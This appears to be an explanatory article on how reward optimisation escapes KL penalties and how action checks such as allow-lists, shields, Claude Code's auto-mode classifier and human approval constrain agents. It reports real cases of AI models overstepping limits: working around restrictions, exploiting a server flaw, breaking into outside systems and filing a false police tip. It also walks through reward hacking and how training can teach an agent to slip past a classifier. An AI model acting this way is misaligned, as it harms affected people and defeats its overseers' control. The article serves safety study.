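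Measuring distance by total variation instead can make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could move 1% of its probability to an action that the trusted people never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the base policy imitates the people perfectly.

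### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, played the student and served as the base policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

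The researchers first tried the usual penalty with a fixed β, but it was either too weak once the agent found a good strategy or so strong that the agent never learned. They instead built a network that could not exceed a set limit on total divergence per episode, and raised that limit gradually during training.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget moving towards silence but could not always keep the student quiet.

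GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts from the trained agents and the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

In one transcript, the teacher stayed silent after the student said "I didn't want to bother you." The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering such remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data, although it was within 10 nats of the model trained on that data.

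The experiment shows that an optimised policy can stay close to its base model and still follow a simple pattern that people rarely would. The reason may differ from the one in the theorem. Language models give repeated text a higher probability with each repetition, which by itself would let the agent stay silent with little further divergence from the base model. The experiment also used only three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

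### Why total divergence matters

Most of the agent's divergence came from the first few silent turns. Afterwards, the base model itself expected silence, so continuing cost almost nothing.

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same. This halved the average divergence per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat agent. The share of empty turns rose for that agent and stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent, so a lower average divergence per token doesn't necessarily mean that an agent behaves more like the base model.

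If switching to a bad strategy adds a one-off 15 nats to the total divergence from the trusted policy, it raises the average by 0.06 nats per token in a text of 256 tokens, but by only 0.0015 in one of 10,000. A limit on the average therefore becomes weaker as the text gets longer. Developers who want to prevent such a switch have to limit the total for the whole episode, or for an agent's whole period of operation.

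### Limits and replies

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run Solomonoff induction and that their base model and training were too weak to show the full failure. Staying silent was simple and earned a high reward, but the experiment did not test whether high-reward strategies are simple in general. The researchers also accept that any penalty strong enough to prevent inhuman behaviour might limit how far an AI could surpass people.

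This last limit drew the most discussion in the comments on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if we can extend past rewards to new situations, we can probably extend our sense of normal behaviour too. The first reader thought rewards extend further, since we could recognise a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it were unlike anything a person would do.

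A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which a classifier mislabels because of tiny changes to many pixels. The reader suggested also applying the penalty to summaries of the text. But a summary cannot diverge more than the text it comes from, so this would add a safeguard only if it used something other than the same base model to define which summaries are normal.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

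*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a different weakness that remains even if the base model is a perfect imitator. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the base model.

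Suppose rewards under the base model exceed t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, so the average reward is 2. A policy raises the probability of exceeding one large threshold t to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average reward is about 22, however large t is.

| t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain for the same divergence if rewards followed a bell curve of width 1 |
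|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the base model 99.99% of the time, so its answers are almost exactly as useful as before. If the extreme rewards are errors, the rise in average reward doesn't reflect better answers. The formula for the optimum also no longer applies, because Z is infinite for every β. The objective has no finite best value, as happens with log-likelihood when a density collapses onto one data point.

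The last column follows from the formula for π*. For a bell curve of width σ, the gain in reward is σ√(2KL), so the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough raises the optimal policy's true quality as high as desired.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest outliers. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence from the trusted policy by about 13 nats and the average reward by about 0.02. These results suggest that the models' scores have light tails, but the errors are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring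 theorem may not apply.

Bounding the reward removes the problem of heavy tails, but it does not solve the problem Cohen and colleagues raise, because their theorem already assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

### The penalty in practice

The KL penalty has had mixed results in experiments with language models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without reference to a base model. The larger model did worse than before training at every setting they tried, while a well-tuned KL penalty gave good results even with a learning rate at least ten times as high.

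But small changes in β could turn a good run into a bad one, and the right value differed between models trained on the same data. The divergence was also not a reliable sign of collapse. With the entropy bonus, the two models ended at almost the same distance from their starting points, yet only the larger one collapsed.

Sometimes no tested value of the penalty weight β prevents a model from exploiting its grader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a language model that graded its answers. The exploitation was similar at every weight tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, according to a stronger grader.

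The KL penalty also slows learning. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used one, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo have since dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the squared size of the reward's gradient instead, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. This worked better than a KL penalty in their tests on summaries and mathematics. However, a gradient penalty cannot detect an error that covers a wide, flat region of the reward. Moya and colleagues point out that a checker that accepts every answer has a gradient of zero, however many answers are wrong.

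Other methods correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the KL penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty.

Dandapanthula and colleagues have experts label the outputs that an optimised model might favour. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, all equally likely under the base model, with a combined probability of 0.1%, and the reward overrates them all. By their theorem, even after 71,000 labels on the base model's own samples, there would be a 95% probability that a strongly optimised model still produces bad outputs at least 10% of the time. With their sampling method, 1,536 labels would be enough to find and correct all 100 with 95% probability.

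### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits how much the policy can raise the probability of each action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising. MIRI announced the proposal in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

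A quantiliser ranks the base model's actions by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

At q = 0.01, an action with a base probability of 0.000001 is chosen with a probability of at most 0.0001. For any non-negative harm c(a), the expected harm is also at most 1/q times the base model's, even if nobody knows what the harm is. An engineer can get the same guarantee by drawing 1,000 actions from the base model and picking one of the ten best at random.

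This quantiliser's KL divergence from the base model is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats. A policy with a KL limit of 4.6 nats could raise the same one-in-a-million action to a probability of 38%. The KL limit applies to an average over actions, so a policy can use all of it on one action, while a quantiliser limits each action's probability separately.

To keep this protection over time, the quantiliser has to choose whole plans. If it makes ten separate choices with q = 0.01, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Choosing whole plans would also limit the strategy in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. If the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy's plan a probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses that plan with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

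The limit is still relative to the imitator's probabilities, so an action that people never take can remain possible. The method is also useful only when fairly common actions do much better than average. If a good plan has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will almost never choose it, and lowering q enough to make it likely would also allow rare disasters.

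### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy changes the imitator. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. The leftover probability is the chance that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses describe what a driver would do at an obstacle.

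| | Brake | Steer around it | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 70% | 26.7% | 3.3% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The ordinary imitator averages the hypotheses' predictions and so assigns accelerating a 3.3% probability, which an optimiser could then raise. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because two plausible hypotheses do.

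To choose the set, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the true description of the people has prior weight w and α is less than δw, that description stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − δ.

While the truth is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Therefore

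KL(policy‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖people)

and any limit on the first is also a limit on the second. If the people would never take an action, no policy with a finite budget can take it. This closes the gap that the theorem exploits.

The agent needs people to answer its questions, and sometimes it has no permitted action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite. The probability of asking therefore exceeds any fixed level, such as 10%, at only a finite number of steps. The total number of questions can still be infinite, since a probability that falls as 1/√t is consistent with the theorem.

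The imitator is also intractable, because it has to compare every computable hypothesis. Choosing α requires a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which could be extremely small. Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with the imitator and call for a major industry effort to approximate it. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

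*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a more practical method along these lines. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output y, and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities given to y) / (average of all k probabilities given to y)

If the method accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. With the three hypotheses above as its models and s = 2, it would never accelerate, because two of the models give that action zero probability. Each attempt would have an 85% chance of success, so with R = 3 the method would abstain only 0.3% of the time.

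*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models that it identifies as unsafe for a task. Both versions depend on enough of the models being safe. If the models all learned from similar text, they may all assign some probability to the same simple action that no person would take, and the method would then allow that action because the models agree.

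## Checking actions before they take effect

Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and check each action before it takes effect. The sampling rules and repetition penalties described earlier do this for single tokens. Other checks apply to whole actions, such as a shell command, a turn of the steering wheel or a published forecast.

### Lists of permitted actions

The simplest check compares a proposed action with a list of allowed actions. The system runs the action if it is on the list, and otherwise refuses it or passes it to another check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a list in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The list contains tools that can't change anything, such as tools for reading files and searching text, and users can add their own rules.

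A list can also limit an action's target. The software developer Simon Willison points out that an agent can't send private data to an arbitrary web address if its web-fetching tool opens only pages on named domains.

A strict list of permitted actions stops a destructive command whatever the model's reasons or confidence. But the list doesn't account for context, so it also allows bad uses of permitted actions. For example, it would let a car brake at a green light, or let a forecaster publish a forecast of 0.97 that makes a bank run likely. An empty reply contains no action to refuse, and an agent can keep reading the same file until it reaches some other limit.

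Lists also tend to become too broad, because narrow ones interrupt people's work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule permitting some shell commands by June 2026. 5% permitted any shell command, and another 43% permitted whole programming-language interpreters, which is nearly equivalent.

Refusing a bad action doesn't make the model choose the right one. The earlier learner can't tell five contexts apart. Forbidding the easy action and sampling again would raise the probability of each hard action from 14% to 20%. This would prevent the loop, but the learner would still pick a wrong action four times out of five.

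### Shields

A shield is a program that replaces an action if it would break a formal rule. It works as follows:

1. An engineer defines the states that must never occur, such as a collision.
2. Using a model of the system, the engineer works out the safe states, from which it is always possible to avoid the forbidden ones.
3. During use, the shield predicts where each proposed action leads. If the result is not a safe state, the shield substitutes an action that keeps the system safe.

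Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The policy chooses an action every half second. If the policy proposes holding this speed 45 metres from a stationary obstacle, the car would have only 35 metres left at the next decision, so the shield brakes instead. At 60 metres, the same proposal would leave 50 metres, so the shield allows it.

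This gives a guarantee only if the sensors and the model of the car are accurate. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and braking at 45 metres is too late.

A shield also catches only the failures its rules describe. A car that stays stopped at a green light because it copies its last action doesn't break a rule against collisions. The engineer could require the car to move when the light is green and the road is clear, but the shield would then have to identify the light's color correctly. For a language model, a minimum length can rule out an empty reply, and a cap on identical tool calls can end a simple loop.

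Formal rules are less useful when the harm depends on intentions or on other people's reactions. A rule about file deletions can't detect a permitted edit made for a bad reason. To stop a forecast that steers its readers, a shield could require the forecast to equal the event's true chance once the forecast is published, but the engineer would need to know how readers would respond to every possible forecast.

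### Classifiers that approve or block tool calls

Whether a command is harmful often depends on what the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user might have meant only the local copies. A list of permitted commands would either let this deletion through or, if it excluded branch deletion, block many legitimate requests.

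Claude Code's auto mode therefore uses a language model as a classifier. As Anthropic first described it, the process has five steps:

1. Actions on the permitted list and file edits inside the current project run without a classifier check.
2. For any other action, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the proposed one. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.
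3. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or stops if nobody is available.

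The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations because they could lead it to approve a bad action. Anthropic found evidence of this risk in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A monitor that read one model's reasoning would have missed that model's incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

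A classifier that examines only actions can't catch a harmless-looking action taken for a bad reason, though a monitor that reads the chain of thought might if the reason appears there. Neither check is designed to judge whether a published forecast will change its readers' behaviour. An empty reply contains no tool call, so the classifier has nothing to examine.

### Measured error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

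besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much worse results. The testers gave Claude Code four kinds of task, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. A language model labelled the resulting 253 actions, with some human verification, and counted 142 as harmful. Auto mode missed 115 of them.

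The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 actions never reached the classifier because an earlier step allowed them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that did reach it. Auto mode's overall error rate therefore depends on its permitted list as well as its classifier.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' sessions, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
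| Employees' sessions, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, both stages | 5.7% | not reported |
| Stress test, 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Dangerous commands inserted into 1,053 test sessions | 11% | not reported |

The tests used different tasks and different definitions of a harmful action, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier before August 2026. None of these rates is likely to hold for every use.

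A low rate of successful attacks can also be weak evidence that the classifier works. In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them.

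### When harmful actions are rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes. The table applies Anthropic's rates, 17% missed and 0.4% false alarms, to 100,000 actions.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
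| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 2% |

The classifier blocks the same proportion of harmful actions in every row, but when harmful actions are rare, nearly all its alarms are false. At one harmful action in 1,000, the first stage alone would block 93 of the 100 harmful actions, along with about 8,500 harmless ones. A person reviewing all those alarms would soon learn to dismiss them. In auto mode, however, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm.

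Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If an agent proposed only harmful actions and the classifier independently missed each one 17% of the time, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% over three attempts and 84% over ten. A limit on consecutive blocks reduces this risk.

### Abstaining when uncertain

An agent can also stop or ask for help when its confidence is low. Suppose it has a probability p of being right, a wrong action costs W and asking costs A. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)W, so the agent should ask when

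p < 1 − A/W

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the model should act only when it is at least 95% confident. For a calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, this threshold lowers the error rate on the actions it takes from 25% to 2.5%, but the model then acts in only one case in ten.

Abstaining when no action is probable enough works well for the learner that can't tell five contexts apart. Its most likely action has a probability of only 30%, so it would ask for help instead of starting a loop. But once a text loop has started, the probability of the next token approaches one, so a threshold on that probability would never stop it. A threshold would also miss the car that copies its last action, which is 99% confident, and the forecaster that publishes 0.97, which turns out to be nearly right. The pessimistic imitator avoids part of this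 problem by asking for help when plausible hypotheses disagree, even if their average prediction is confident.

For text, a threshold on an output's total probability would reject good long translations along with empty ones. Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning, which is a better measure unless later training has made the model overconfident.

The agent also needs a safe way to stop. A car can't safely stop in the middle of a motorway, and an agent partway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

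### Asking a person to confirm

For actions that are hard to undo, the system can show a person the exact command and run it only after approval. A careful reviewer could catch a destructive command, an empty report or an obvious loop, but can't tell from the command alone whether a plausible action was chosen for a bad reason. Reviewers may also miss a forecast that influences its readers. If they check past forecasts of 0.97 for the bank, they will find that a run followed 94% of the time, so the forecasts will look accurate.

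People approve nearly all of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's first account of auto mode puts the approval rate at 93%, and the August 2026 article puts it at 97%. People may still be reading the requests, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless.

A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

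Auto mode blocked the same command in 937 of the 1,053 cases. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The study also doesn't show how well an expert reviews a rare request about an important system, because it measured how people respond to one unexpected command among many routine ones.

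Data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because a language model graded the harm and users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

Asking users for approval less often may help. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections probably concerned quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

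### Classifiers can learn shortcuts too

An action classifier trained on labelled examples with the log loss can learn a shortcut. Suppose half the training actions are harmful, and 98% of the harmful ones contain a delete command, compared with 2% of the harmless ones. A classifier that checks only for delete commands is right 98% of the time and has a loss of 0.098 nats. If only half the harmful actions in real use involve deletion, it will miss the other half.

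A classifier can also get a low loss without distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier gives every action a 0.1% probability of harm, its average loss is 0.008 nats and its accuracy is 99.9%. Every action gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the harmful ones. Developers therefore need to measure missed harm and false alarms separately.

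Auto mode's classifier is a general language model following written instructions, so its errors don't show what training on labelled actions would produce. Still, some of them resemble shortcuts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the action. Changes to its instructions hadn't fixed this without causing more problems than they solved.

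### Training an agent to pass the check

A classifier's miss rate applies to the actions an agent currently proposes. If developers train the agent on whether its actions pass, the training favours actions the classifier misses.

Suppose an agent can finish a task only by deleting files without permission. In 100 attempts, it gives up nine times and proposes a deletion 91 times. The classifier blocks 90 of those deletions and misses one, a miss rate of 1.1%. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, only the missed deletion is rewarded. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy gives that deletion a probability of 99.6%, so the same classifier now misses nearly every deletion the agent proposes.

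Log-likelihood training can produce a milder version of this effect. If developers fine-tune the agent on every attempt the classifier didn't block, the data contain nine cases of giving up and one deletion that the classifier missed. An agent that fits these data perfectly makes that deletion 10% of the time, up from 1%.

Developers can reduce this pressure by not using the classifier's decisions as a reward or a filter for training data. They also need to remeasure its miss rate whenever the agent changes. Separate test data help show whether improvements to the classifier are real. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

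### Models that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which Claude exceeded its permissions. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact from the cases it had found.

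Claude Haiku 4.5 once sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Submitting a form is an ordinary action on most websites, so a list of permitted action types could easily have allowed the false tip. A list of permitted sites could have prevented the submission, and a confirmation step would have given a person the chance to stop it.

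These cases show that restricting one route may not stop a model from reaching the same result by another. Log-likelihood training may not have caused the behaviour, because Anthropic also trained these models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for finishing a task by any route.

When auto mode blocks an action, it instructs the agent not to work around the block but lets it continue. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response that Anthropic has introduced for its own model tests. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape its test environment or gaining unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents the model from trying another route, but a false alarm ends the whole task instead of causing one retry.
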